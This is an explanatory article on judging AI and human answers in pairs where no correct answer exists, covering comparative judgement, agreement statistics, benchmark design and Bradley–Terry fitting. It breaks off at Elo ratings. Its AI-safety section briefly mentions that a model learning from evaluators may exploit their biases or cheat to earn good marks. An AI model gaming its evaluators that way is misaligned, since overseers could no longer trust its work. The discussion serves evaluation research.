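# Comparing AI and Human Answers in Pairs When There Is No Correct Answer

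## Judging answers without an answer key

In pairwise comparison, a judge reads two answers to the same prompt and decides which is better. Researchers use it to evaluate AI models on tasks that have better and worse answers but no correct one, such as legal advice, moral argument, fiction and professional reports. They can combine many of these verdicts into a ranking of models, or of models and human writers together. The whole method is called comparative judgement.

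A thoughtful person could defend either of two opposing replies to the prompt "Is it morally acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments?" One reply might be that it is acceptable within limits, because an experiment that could save many patients, has no workable alternative and keeps the animals' pain under control is easier to justify than killing pigs for bacon, which most people already accept. The other might be that it is unacceptable, because pigs suffer and can't consent, and few people would allow the same experiment on a human being with a pig's mental capacities.

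Many AI tests use exact-match grading, in which a program compares the model's answer with a stored one and gives a point if they match. This works for "What is 17 times 24?", where only 408 is right. The quality of a reply to the question about pigs lies mostly in its reasoning, which exact match ignores. Someone would first have to choose "yes" or "no" as the key. A careful argument for the other answer would then score zero, while the chosen word alone would get full marks. Storing a whole essay as the key doesn't help either, since two good essays on the subject may not share a single sentence.

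### Conceptual questions, taste and professional judgement

In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) use "conceptual" for questions like this one, where nobody has realistic access to the true answer and there is no widely accepted method for finding it, but people can still make progress by considering and debating arguments. Most questions in ethics are conceptual, as are questions about free will and consciousness. The Riemann hypothesis is very difficult but not conceptual, because everyone agrees that a proof would settle it. Whether a given chemical causes cancer isn't a conceptual question either.

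The useful part of the definition is its claim about progress. Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Bob could object with cases like the trolley problem, where our intuitions about sacrificing one person to save five seem to depend on more than the number of deaths. Or he could object that the theory has problems when the amounts of well-being are infinite. We can see that both objections are sensible without knowing whether utilitarianism is true. The trolley objection is more central to the theory, though it will always rely on intuition. The objection from infinity is easier to make rigorous, but it becomes nearly irrelevant if Alice has said that the theory covers only finite cases.

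Arguments may be easier to judge than conclusions. Cooper and colleagues concede that they can't justify this theoretically. They point instead to philosophy, where few large debates have been settled but people on both sides recognise many of the same arguments as important. The claim seems right to a point, but it is weaker for arguments that appeal mainly to intuition. Judges tend to rate those arguments according to what they think of the conclusion, as Cooper and colleagues admit of their own ratings.

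Fiction lacks an answer key for a different reason. Two readers can prefer different openings to a ghost story without either being mistaken, and debate may never bring them to agree. An evaluator can measure how readers respond, so the choice of readers matters a great deal. In professional work such as a legal memo, some parts are right or wrong, like a filing deadline or the wording of a statute, and lawyers share standards for much of the rest. They can still differ over what to emphasise, how cautious to be and what the client needs to know, but they probably agree on these more often than readers agree about fiction. Real prompts mix these kinds of question. A memo may depend on what counts as "fair", which is a conceptual question, and also cite a case that doesn't exist.

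### Three ways to judge an answer

The simplest procedure is to show the judge one answer and ask for a score, say from 1 to 10. This assumes that each judge applies the scale consistently over time and that different judges apply it the same way. Automated judges, which are language models prompted or trained to evaluate answers, do badly at this kind of scoring. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 of them on 5,000 prompts and responses. The scores shifted when the same model rated the same response again, and they bunched near the top of the scale, so better and worse responses often tied.

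Rubric scoring also takes one answer at a time, but the judge marks it against a list of criteria written in advance. A rubric for the question about pigs might give a point for discussing alternatives to animal testing, another for weighing the animals' suffering and another for answering an objection. The marks leave a record that anyone can check. The method assumes that the rubric's author foresaw what would make an answer good and that the points add up to quality. But an answer can earn points for mentioning every item even if it reasons badly about all of them, and an original argument that nobody anticipated earns nothing. *Comparative judgement in education research* (Jones and Davies, 2023) reports a concern from Bisson and colleagues that a rubric may capture the letter of a concept but miss its spirit. This is less of a concern when the criteria describe general virtues of an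 argument, such as clarity or how central a point it attacks, than when they list expected content.

Pairwise comparison uses neither the scale nor the list. It assumes that people are more consistent when they compare two things than when they rate one. For example, Jones and Davies note that people's estimates of an object's weight vary widely, but people agree on which of two objects is heavier. Comparison also removes the effect of differences in strictness, since harsh and lenient judges must both pick A or B.

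It is debatable how far the example of weight applies to essays. No More Marking, a company that sells comparative judgement to schools, has an online game in which people first grade eight shades of purple one by one and then compare them in pairs. According to the company's *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?*, most people get under half right when grading and everything right when comparing. A commenter on the piece objected that people have no practice in grading purples, unlike teachers, who have spent years learning what good writing looks like. The objection seems fair, and only tests on actual writing can answer it.

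One drawback of comparison is that the winner of a pair may only be the less bad of two bad answers. Evaluators can get around this by mixing in pieces whose standard they already know, as exam boards do with scripts from a grade boundary. Another drawback is that a verdict alone doesn't show the judge's reasons. Jones and Davies reply that judges can add written comments, and that researchers can check the resulting scale against other evidence. They also restrict the method to work that needs a holistic judgement, unlike a spelling test, where it would waste time.

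A forced choice also loses information. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) contrast it with asking judges to mark every verdict they consider reasonable. If the form has no box for a tie, a judge who thinks both replies about pigs are equally good has to pick one, and the data will show a preference that the judge doesn't have.

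### From handwriting samples to chatbots

In 1927 the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, proposed a way to measure things that have no physical unit. The examples included handwriting specimens and children's drawings alongside weights and shades of grey. Thurstone started from the observation that the same person, looking at the same pair on different occasions, doesn't always give the same verdict, and turned this inconsistency into a ruler. If a judge prefers one drawing to another half the time, the two sit at the same point on the scale. The more lopsided the split, the further apart they are. (The Bradley–Terry model, which most current rankings use, rests on the same idea.)

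Thurstone required judges to compare a single attribute "about which we can think 'more' or 'less'". He also held that pooling the verdicts of many people is safe only if the group isn't "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements". The second condition is easy to meet for handwriting but hard to meet for the ethics of animal experiments, since a panel of judges may well include people who object to all such experiments and people who object to none.

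Education researchers adopted the method to check whether exam papers from different years or boards were equally hard. Senior examiners compared physical scripts in person, which kept the studies small. Once scripts could be shown on screen, comparison became a practical way to grade the work itself, and No More Marking reports that it has assessed nearly three million pieces of writing since 2017. A hundred essays make 4,950 possible pairs, but *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025) analysed 101 datasets and concluded that about ten comparisons per item are generally enough.

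Chatbot users now do the same job when a chatbot shows them two replies, as it sometimes will, and asks which they prefer. The company uses their choices, along with millions of others, to improve later replies. In the common version of this training, developers fit a model that predicts people's preferences and then train the chatbot to give replies that the model rates highly. The judges' habits therefore matter more, because they can now shape the chatbot's replies as well as distort a ranking.

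### Reliability, validity and agreement

Reliability is how consistently a result would repeat with other judges or pairs. Validity is how well it reflects the quality it is meant to measure. A result can have one without the other. No More Marking found that when its human and automated judges disagreed badly about a pupil's work, it was usually because the humans had reacted to the handwriting. A panel whose members all favoured neat handwriting would produce a very repeatable ranking, but that ranking would partly measure handwriting.

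Researchers can test reliability directly by dividing the judges at random into two groups, building a scale from each group's verdicts and correlating the two scales. In one case reported by Jones and Davies, with 18 test responses, the correlation was .896. Another statistic, scale separation reliability, needs only one set of verdicts. It estimates how much of the spread in the scores is real rather than measurement error. *Comparative Judgement*, from the English exam board AQA, cites a review in which this figure ranged from .73 to .99. The statistic can overstate a scale's reliability, and Kinnear and colleagues recommend a threshold of .8 instead of the customary .7.

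Validity is harder to establish because there is no answer key. Researchers usually check what else the scores correlate with. In one study that Jones and Davies describe, judges compared pupils' answers to an open-ended mathematics test. The pupils' mathematics grades predicted the resulting scores but their English grades didn't, which is decent evidence that the judges were responding to the mathematics and not to fluent prose.

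The statistic that most often appears in work on AI is the agreement rate, which is how often two judges give the same verdict on the same pair. It always looks better than it is, because judges who never read the answers would still agree some of the time. If two judges each toss a fair coin, they will agree on half the pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

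With 70% observed agreement and 50% expected by chance, kappa is 0.20 divided by 0.50, or 0.4. This means the judges' agreement is two fifths of the way from chance to perfect. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* explains that fair coins are only one way to model chance agreement. Cohen's own version of kappa uses weighted coins that match how often each judge picks each option. Suppose two judges are comparing a model's answers with a human's, and each prefers the model 75% of the time. If their verdicts are independent, both will pick the model on 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25% of pairs and both will pick the human on 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25%, so they will agree on 62.5% of pairs by chance. Against that baseline, 70% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.2.

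Correcting for chance agreement can make a large difference. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which tested 21 automated judges, equates 85% agreement on MT-Bench, a widely used set of chatbot questions, with a kappa of about 0.48. These figures imply chance agreement of around 71%. The paper attributes the gap between agreement and kappa to balanced labels, but that is hard to reconcile with Cohen's formula, because two judges who each pick both options equally often would agree by chance half the time. Verdicts that heavily favor one option would explain the gap better.

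Kappa can also be too low. If the model writes the better answer three times in four, two careful judges will both tend to choose it, and the formula counts part of their agreement as chance. A low kappa also doesn't show that the judges were careless. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish between lapses of attention, real differences in how people read the task, and arbitrary picks made when people are forced to choose. Treating the majority verdict as the truth hides these differences. When they used five commercial models to rate the toxicity of online comments, the model chosen using the usual agreement measures did 34% worse than the one chosen after allowing for more than one reasonable rating. That task involved scoring single comments, but the same problem can arise with pairs.

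### Why AI safety researchers care

Many safety researchers hope AI systems will do much of alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, argues that this depends heavily on evaluation. If people can tell good work from bad, they can train a model on their judgments, or at least keep adjusting it until its work improves. If they can't, the model may learn to exploit its evaluators' biases or cheat in ways that earn good marks.

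For much research the problem is manageable, because experiments and proofs can expose evaluators' mistakes. Conceptual research has neither, so people think and argue until they reach a view, but don't find out afterwards whether it was right. Carlsmith includes philosophy in this category, along with parts of alignment research, such as working out how a system might become dangerous before any system has. Humans have a weak record in such fields, where disagreement is wide and persistent. But an evaluator only needs to recognise work as good as the best human experts produce, not to know the truth, and philosophers agree more about what counts as a strong paper than about who is right. Carlsmith still sees the remaining disagreement as a reason for pessimism.

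A later essay, Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, explains why philosophy may be the hardest case. Forecasts eventually come true or fail, so researchers can grade old ones and learn whose judgement to trust. Ethical judgements never get that kind of feedback, and there may be no single correct way to extend our moral practices to something like experiments on pigs. AIs will still have to extend human concepts to new cases. Carlsmith's main example is manipulation. A system that was far better than people at predicting people's reactions would have to decide which ways of talking to them are acceptable, and it couldn't always ask them, because the phrasing of the question might determine the answer. One of the remedies Carlsmith suggests is drawing on the best human judges, who can often recognise good reasoning that they couldn't have produced.

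Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, are less confident that such judges will be good enough. They single out tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Their example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light. A panel of those physicists comparing two papers on optics might well have agreed and preferred the wrong one. Physicists eventually abandoned the aether because experiments contradicted it. Training makes this problem worse because a model that learns from human approval will tend to keep the errors that its reviewers are least likely to catch.

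Researchers can partly test judges even on questions that have no answer key. Carlsmith suggests planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, finding people who miss them, and then seeing whether AI help lets those people catch them. Whoever planted a mistake knows where it is, so there is an answer key for that one mistake.

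## Building the evaluation: prompts, answers and pairs

Researchers can check a judge against a planted mistake, but most comparisons don't contain one. The result then depends heavily on decisions researchers make before judging begins: which prompts to use, who writes the answers, what the judges see and which answers to pair. Each of these decisions can change a ranking even if all the judges are careful.

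### Where the prompts come from

Chatbot logs are the easiest source of realistic prompts. WildChat is a public collection of about a million conversations between ordinary users and ChatGPT. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a prompt, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for one. Logs contain vague and badly worded requests that researchers wouldn't think to invent. They also contain many messages like "hi", and each log represents only the people who use that service.

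Forums offer longer stories with real conflicts, such as Reddit posts where people ask whether they were in the wrong. But the poster has already selected the facts that seem to matter, and usually tells only one side. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers that test the moral competence of language models and found that only one made the model pick out the morally relevant details from a raw stream of information. Just 20% of the papers used real-world cases, while 54% used artificial dilemmas like the trolley problem.

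Books and coursework are better sources of difficult arguments. Cooper and colleagues collected short texts that each defend a position, along with critiques of those texts. They adapted 168 of the positions from books, 108 from magazines, blogs and forums, and 41 from volunteers' philosophy coursework. These sources provide good arguments about questions that philosophers already discuss, but users may ask different questions. Published advice columns contain real dilemmas, each with a professional's reply that can serve as the human baseline (the human-written answers that researchers compare with the model's).

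For paid work, researchers can start from an official list of what people in each job do, so that someone else has decided what the job consists of. For *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, practitioners wrote tasks and matched them to the US Department of Labor's list (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). But written tasks can cover only part of the list, and GDPval leaves out work that relies on unwritten knowledge, proprietary software or conversations with other people.

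### Two ways to filter a million chats

Logs need heavy filtering. For *WildBench*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) filtered WildChat down to 1,024 tasks. They dropped messages under 10 tokens (words or parts of words) or over 3,000, conversations of more than five turns, toxic material and anything not in English. They also removed near-duplicates and kept only the last conversation from each device, so that a few heavy users couldn't dominate. Three models then rated each task's difficulty, and the team discarded those that all three rated easy or very easy. They sampled 1,500 of the rest at random, which kept the mix of topics close to the original, and human reviewers removed the nonsensical ones.

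In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated nearly all of this with a pipeline, BenchBuilder, and used it to make the Arena-Hard benchmark. They took 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, removed duplicates, non-English prompts and longer conversations, and grouped the rest into 4,000 topics. GPT-4-Turbo gave each prompt one point for each of seven qualities it showed: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. They dropped prompts with fewer than six points and topics that averaged fewer than five, then picked 250 of the remaining topics at random and took two prompts from each. They estimate the cost at about $500.

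The six-point threshold is a problem for questions that have no correct answer. "Is it morally acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments?" has no single well-defined output, and a good reply to it doesn't depend mainly on technical accuracy. It would lose those two points, which is enough to exclude it. Lin and colleagues count over 57% of Arena-Hard as coding and debugging, and Li and colleagues concede that their seven qualities may favour technical subjects. The question about pigs would have a better chance of getting into WildBench. At around eleven tokens it is just long enough, and only one of the three models would then need to rate it harder than "easy".

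Filtering out easy prompts is useful because any decent model can answer them, so verdicts on them are mostly noise. Li and colleagues tested this by running BenchBuilder on WildChat and comparing 250 of the selected prompts with 250 random ones. Model rankings from the filtered set had a rank correlation of 0.915 with those from Chatbot Arena's voters (1 would mean the same order), compared with 0.455 for the random set. But they also found that the stronger model's win rate tended to rise with the prompt's quality score. A claim like "model A wins 70% of the time" therefore depends partly on the prompts, and someone who mostly asks easy questions may hardly notice the difference between the models.

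Newer benchmarks have corrected some of this. The second version of Arena-Hard adds 250 creative-writing prompts to 500 hard ones, and *JudgeArena* (2026), a software framework for running such comparisons, includes a multilingual version in 23 languages. LMArena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, now has separate categories for expert-level prompts and for occupations. These categories partly address the complaint in *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) that a single overall score often hides how differently models perform on different types of prompt. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a method that doesn't need a log. Users occasionally see a second reply during their own chats, from a randomly chosen competing model, and say which reply they prefer.

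Other successors kept the real prompts but dropped pairwise comparison. *Prosa* (2026) scores replies to real Brazilian Portuguese chats against yes-or-no criteria. For *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) drew 200 sessions at random from about 18,000 on their company's service for scientists. They used each user's first message word for word, with its attachments, and had automated judges apply a rubric. They kept the 178 sessions that all nine models ran to completion. This rule puts every model on the same tasks, but it probably removes sensitive questions more often than bland ones, because some models decline requests on safety grounds. Using only the first message also leaves out useful context, because users often explain what they want in the second.

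### When the model has already read the answer

If a prompt was on the internet before a model was trained, the model may have seen it together with a published answer. In ordinary exams this is called contamination, and it means the model can repeat memorized answers. Its effect is less obvious when there is no correct answer. A model that has read an advice columnist's reply could closely paraphrase it, and judges would then be comparing the reply with its own paraphrase. The model could also take the best points from a whole forum thread that the human writer never saw. In either case, we would learn little about how the model handles a new dilemma.

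Snoswell and colleagues found that 66 of their 69 papers used fixed sets of cases, many of them widely available. The simplest way to keep prompts out of training data is to keep them private. Lin and colleagues arranged for WildChat's maintainers to leave the sampled conversations out of the public release, and Brueckner and colleagues keep their tasks private. But outsiders then can't check whether the prompts are any good. Researchers can also write new prompts, generate them at the time of the test, or use only material published after the models' training ended. These methods are less effective for questions in ethics, because a new prompt about pigs is still about animal experiments, and any large model has been trained on a great deal of text about those. That seems acceptable, since human experts have read a lot about them too.

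### Who writes the answers, and under what conditions

What it means for a model to beat a human baseline depends on whether the human answers came from specialists or students, and on how long they had to write them. For GDPval, one of the more demanding examples, Patwardhan and colleagues required at least four years of experience in the occupation, and the experts they hired averaged 14. Recruits also had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. The tasks took an expert seven hours on average. Pay matters as well, because a writer on a flat fee per answer has a reason to hurry.

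Many studies give none of these details. *HumanVQA* (2026) audits 101 benchmarks that test models on images. Of these, 49 report a human baseline, and only one of those states a time limit. Image questions usually have correct answers, so time probably matters less for them than for an essay, which a writer can keep improving for hours.

The human and the model should also get the same instructions, but this is hard to do. GDPval's tasks are based on professionals' own experience, so the expert may know things about the client that aren't in the prompt. Patwardhan and colleagues tried to write all of the context into the request, and found that models did worse when some was missing. The mismatch is larger when researchers use published texts as the human answers. In *Expert Preference-based Evaluation of Automated Related Work Generation*, Şahinuç, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) had models write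 the section of a scientific paper that discusses earlier research. They used the published sections as a guide to the preferences of the scientists who wrote them. The models worked from the titles, abstracts and introductions of the cited papers, while the scientists could have read those papers in full and had never seen the prompt. Şahinuç and colleagues sensibly treat the published section as one expert's preference and not as the best possible answer. They also check a model's claims only against the material it was given.

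Models give different answers when asked the same thing twice, so results from one sample per prompt partly reflect luck. Patwardhan and colleagues took three samples per prompt from each model and had three experts grade each sample. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model over 220 tasks, and each took more than an hour. Few research teams can afford this. With a fixed budget, extra prompts usually help more than extra samples, since they also reduce the effect of which prompts happened to be chosen. Researchers shouldn't generate several answers, submit the best and compare it with a person's only attempt without saying so. In one experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues let GPT-5 choose among four attempts, but they reported it separately as a test of what such help adds.

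Length and format are the hardest conditions to match. When Li and colleagues told Llama-3.1-70B to answer in more detail, its Arena-Hard score rose from 44.5 to 53.5. After they adjusted the scores statistically for length and formatting, the detailed version scored slightly lower than the ordinary one (39.8 against 41.7). WildBench uses a cruder correction that turns a slight win into a tie if the winning answer is longer by more than a set number of characters. Şahinuç and colleagues count length as part of the task and check whether it is within a set tolerance of the original.

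All of these have drawbacks. A longer reply about pigs might be longer because it answers an objection that the shorter one ignores, and WildBench's rule would cancel that advantage. It seems best to give humans and models the same word limit at the start, so that deciding what to leave out is part of the task for both. Similarly, if the human answers are plain paragraphs, researchers can ask the models for plain paragraphs, instead of stripping out headings and bullet points that the model used to organise its answer.

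### What the judge sees

Blinding, which means hiding who or what wrote each answer, is standard but often fails. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but didn't change the style. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. Cooper and colleagues hid the source of each critique from the raters, except in some early ratings, but acknowledge that it is often obvious when a language model wrote one.

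A leak of this kind can do harm even if the judges are not biased against AI. In Cooper and colleagues' dataset, the critiques written by models are disproportionately weak, and the long ones written by the researchers are almost always strong. A judge who recognised the style could get most of the ratings right without weighing the arguments.

Researchers can reduce the leak by cleaning up the answers. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which reuses GDPval's tasks with an automated judge, passes every piece of work through a shared program that extracts sanitised content and images of the pages. Rewriting all the answers in one neutral style would hide more, but it would also remove differences in structure and appearance, which GDPval's graders often took into account and a client would too. A simpler check is to ask judges, after each verdict, to guess which answer came from a model. If they guess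 no better than chance, the blinding worked. If they do better, researchers can at least see whether the verdicts differ when the guess was wrong.

The order of the two answers needs to vary, because both human and automated judges can favour an answer for its position. An automated judge can assess each pair twice, once in each order. Li and colleagues run all 500 prompts this way, so each model gets 1,000 verdicts. People can't judge a pair afresh once they have read both answers, so human studies randomise the order and make sure each source comes first about half the time.

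The win rate depends on how evaluators count ties. Suppose that a model is compared with a human expert 100 times and wins 40, ties 25 and loses 35. Counting a tie as half a win gives a win rate of 52.5%, and counting only outright wins gives 40%. *Joules-to-GDP* counts a tie as a success, following one of GDPval's own measures, which would give 65%. That figure is reasonable for someone who wants to know how often the model's work could replace the expert's, but people will easily misread it as the model being better 65% of the time. WildBench's judge can choose "much better" or "slightly better" in either direction, or a tie, and a slight win counts for half as much as a big one. This keeps more information, provided that judges agree on what "slightly" means.

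The wording of the question probably matters more than any of this, and studies often report little about it. "Which reply is better?" lets judges choose their own standard. On the question about pigs, one judge may reward rigour and another sympathy for the animals. "Which is more useful to someone who hasn't made up their mind?" favours a reply that sets out both sides. "Which would you give a student?" favours clarity and accuracy, and a reply could lose for being too advanced. "Which is more convincing?" seems the worst of these for moral questions, since people tend to be convinced by what they already believe. Thurstone's requirement of a single attribute is a reason to prefer a narrow question. But the narrower the question, the less we learn about overall quality, so a study could ask one broad question and one or two narrow ones.

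Instructions to automated judges can also unintentionally bring back an answer key. Li and colleagues tell the judge to write its own solution before comparing the two answers. This is sensible for a programming problem, but on a moral question, a judge that has just written an essay in favour of experiments on pigs may well mark down the essay against them. WildBench instead gives the judge a list of five to ten questions for each task, which two models drafted and people reviewed. This makes the judge less likely to favour one conclusion, but the comparison is now partly rubric scoring and shares its weaknesses.

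### Which answers meet

Suppose a study has ten sources of answers, say eight models and two human experts, and 50 prompts. Ten sources make 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, so comparing every pair on every prompt takes 45 × 50 = 2,250 comparisons. Comparing the other nine sources with one fixed source takes only 9 × 50 = 450. Running each pair in both orders doubles either figure. The gap widens quickly as sources are added, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of sources.

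| Design (10 sources, 50 prompts) | Comparisons | Direct meetings between two ordinary sources |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 2,250 | 50 |
| One fixed opponent | 450 | 0 |
| Three fixed opponents, which also meet each other | 1,200 | 0 |
| 450 comparisons spread evenly over all pairs | 450 | 10 |

With a fixed opponent, the other nine models are ranked only indirectly, on the assumption that if A does better than B against the opponent, A would also beat B. This assumption can fail when A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, perhaps because the judge notices different virtues in each pairing. With B as the fixed opponent, A wins and C loses, so the ranking is A, B, C. With C as the opponent, it is B, C, A. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found inconsistencies of this kind in automated judges, and rankings that were very sensitive to the choice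 of opponent. It recommends comparing all the models with each other and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the results.

The opponent's strength matters too. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) compared every pair of 22 models on the second version of Arena-Hard, which took 173,250 comparisons for each automated judge. They then used each model in turn as the fixed opponent, with 16,500 comparisons each time, and checked how well the resulting ranking matched the full one. Middling models made the best opponents. With one of the judges, the mid-ranked Gemma 3 27B gave a rank correlation of 0.957, while the strongest model, o3, gave the lowest, 0.818. o3 beat all of the other models on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and those prompts gave almost no information about which of the other models were better. Very weak opponents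 also did badly.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also calculated how many prompts a study needs. If one model beats another on 55% of the prompts that separate them, detecting the difference reliably takes 617 such prompts. With o3 as the opponent, only 45% of prompts separate a typical pair of models, so the study would need 1,372 prompts in total. Even with the most informative opponent it would need 1,012, which is still more than the benchmark has. A study with 50 prompts and a fixed opponent can detect large differences but is very unlikely to rank close models reliably.

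This is a problem for older benchmarks. *JudgeArena* lists a GPT-4 version from November 2023 as a common opponent, and current models presumably beat it on nearly every prompt. Human baselines will have the same problem wherever models pull well ahead. A human opponent is still the right choice for testing whether a model matches people, but it may then be a poor choice for ranking models. Patwardhan and colleagues anticipate this and suggest replacing the human answers with stronger models' answers over time.

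One compromise is to use several anchor answers, which are reference answers of different and roughly known quality. WildBench does something close to this by comparing each model with a strong, a middling and a weak model and averaging the results. Any new model then has at least one opponent near its level, unless it is much better than all three. In the example of ten sources, this requires 1,200 comparisons, a little over half as many as the full design.

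The 450 comparisons that a fixed opponent needs are also enough to compare all 45 pairs directly, on ten prompts each. Each source then takes part in 90 comparisons, and no single opponent can distort the ranking. This is often the better choice for a one-off study. The main advantage of a fixed opponent is that a leaderboard can add an eleventh model with 50 new comparisons, without repeating the old ones. With only two or three models, there is no reason to limit the number of comparisons, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing the models directly.

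Adaptive selection uses the verdicts so far to decide which pair comes next. If A has beaten B nine times out of nine, a tenth comparison would add little, and the judge's time is better spent on two sources that look evenly matched. This saves comparisons, but it can also make a scale look more reliable than it is. Researchers can also use judgments to select the answers themselves. Cooper and colleagues had models write many critiques and added those on which their best automated judges disagreed most, along with some that the judges rated highly. This makes the dataset a harder test, and judges will probably agree less on it than on ordinary critiques.

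### What a study should report

Readers can only allow for these choices if they know about them. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 papers in which people evaluated long texts written by models, and checked each for 20 details needed to repeat the study. Only around half gave the guidelines for the judges or justified their choice of qualities to ask about. Very few explained how they chose the sample size. These results probably overstate how well papers report such details, because Mei and colleagues gave credit for any information at all. Their own readers agreed with the lead authors on 81% of the yes-or-no items (kappa 0.51), so whether a paper reports something is partly a matter of judgement. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, researchers who use a human baseline should report the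 number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, and any difference between the human's test and the model's.

A study that compares answers in pairs should state at least:

- where the prompts came from, what the filters removed, and whether the prompts or published answers to them were online before the models' training ended
- who wrote the human answers, with what qualifications, time, pay and tools, and whether they saw the same instructions as the models
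- the exact prompt and settings for each model, how many answers it gave, and whether anyone picked the best
- the length and format of the answers from each source
- who the judges were, the exact question they answered and any guidelines they had
- what the researchers did to hide the source, and how often judges could guess it anyway
- how the order varied, whether judges could declare a tie, and how ties count in the score
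- which sources met, how often, and why the researchers chose any fixed opponent
- how many comparisons the study needed to detect a difference worth caring about

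## From verdicts to scores: the statistical theory

Suppose judges prefer A's answers to B's 70% of the time, and C's to D's 90% of the time. C isn't necessarily better than A, because they faced different opponents. To put all the competitors on one scale, researchers need a statistical model that relates the quality of two answers to the chance that a judge prefers one to the other.

### Two models of a verdict

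Thurstone assumed that an answer doesn't make the same impression every time someone reads it. A judge may be tired, or may notice a weak paragraph that they overlooked before. If we could write down the perceived quality of A's answer on each reading, the values would form a normal distribution (a bell curve) around an average, μ_A. B's would do the same around μ_B. In a comparison, the judge in effect takes one draw from each curve and picks the answer with the larger draw. The difference between two normal draws is also normal, so

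P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / d)

Here d is the standard deviation of the difference, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. In the simplest version, every answer varies by the same amount and independently of the others, so d is the same for all pairs and can serve as the unit of the scale. If A wins 70% of the time, A is 0.52 units better, because 70% of the curve lies below 0.52.

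The independence assumption matters because correlation between two answers can change how often the better one wins. Suppose that each answer's perceived quality has a standard deviation of 1 and that A is half a unit better on average. If the two vary independently, A wins 64% of the time. But if A and B come from two versions of the same AI model, a judge who likes the style of one will probably like the other. With a correlation of 0.9, most of the variation cancels out and A wins 87% of the time, although the average difference in quality is the same. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) adds correlations of this kind to the standard models, but most rankings leave them out.

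The Bradley–Terry model replaces the bell curve with a very similar one, the logistic curve. Ernst Zermelo published it in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Each competitor i has a strength s_i, and

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

Equal strengths give a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Only differences count, so adding 5 to every strength leaves these chances unchanged. The lead is the logarithm of the odds of winning. Ameli and colleagues say researchers usually prefer the logistic curve because it is easier to compute and allows for slightly more upsets. Researchers can also add terms for an answer's length or style to the same equation.

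### Fitting the strengths

Researchers can't observe the strengths directly, so they estimate them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the strengths that make the actual verdicts as probable as possible. For the Bradley–Terry model, each competitor's expected number of wins must then equal its actual number, a condition that Hamilton and Tawn (2024) write out as an equation in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*.

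Take three competitors and ten comparisons per pair. A beats B 7–3, B beats C 7–3 and A beats C 8–2, so A has 15 wins, B has 10 and C has 5. We can set B's strength to 0. The results are symmetrical, so A must be as far above B as C is below. Call that distance s. A's expected wins are then

10 / (1 + exp(−s)) + 10 / (1 + exp(−2s)) = 15

and the solution is s ≈ 0.756. The strengths are 0.756, 0 and −0.756.

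| Pair | Observed | Fitted |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 70% | 68% |
| B beats C | 70% | 68% |
| A beats C | 80% | 82% |

The fit is a compromise. If it set each step at exactly 70%, it would predict that A beats C about 84% of the time. The judges preferred A only 80% of the time, so the fit makes each step a little smaller.

When every pair meets equally often, the fitted strengths depend only on each competitor's total wins. Suppose instead that A beat B 9–1, B beat C 9–1 and A beat C just 6–4. The totals are still 15, 10 and 5, so the strengths remain 0.756, 0 and −0.756, and the model still predicts that A beats C 82% of the time. The model fits these results much worse, but the published scores would be the same, so researchers have to compare the predictions with the results pair by pair to detect the poor fit.

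The method also fails when a competitor wins every comparison, because no finite strength is high enough. Hamilton and Tawn note that this happens often in education, where there are many essays and few comparisons of each. The usual solution is to adjust the number of wins slightly. The software that No More Marking uses has a default adjustment of 0.3, so ten wins out of ten count as 9.7. Against a single opponent, this lowers the estimated chance of winning from 100% to 97% and makes the estimated lead finite. The judges' decisions show that the lead is large, but the adjustment determines its estimated size.

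### Elo ratings and ties

Many leaderboards report strengths on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. Multiplying a Bradley–Terry strength by 400 / ln(10), or about 173.7, converts it to Elo points. Each step in the example is about 131 points, and A is about 263 points above C.

Chess federations do more than rescale the strengths, however. They update the ratings after each game:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

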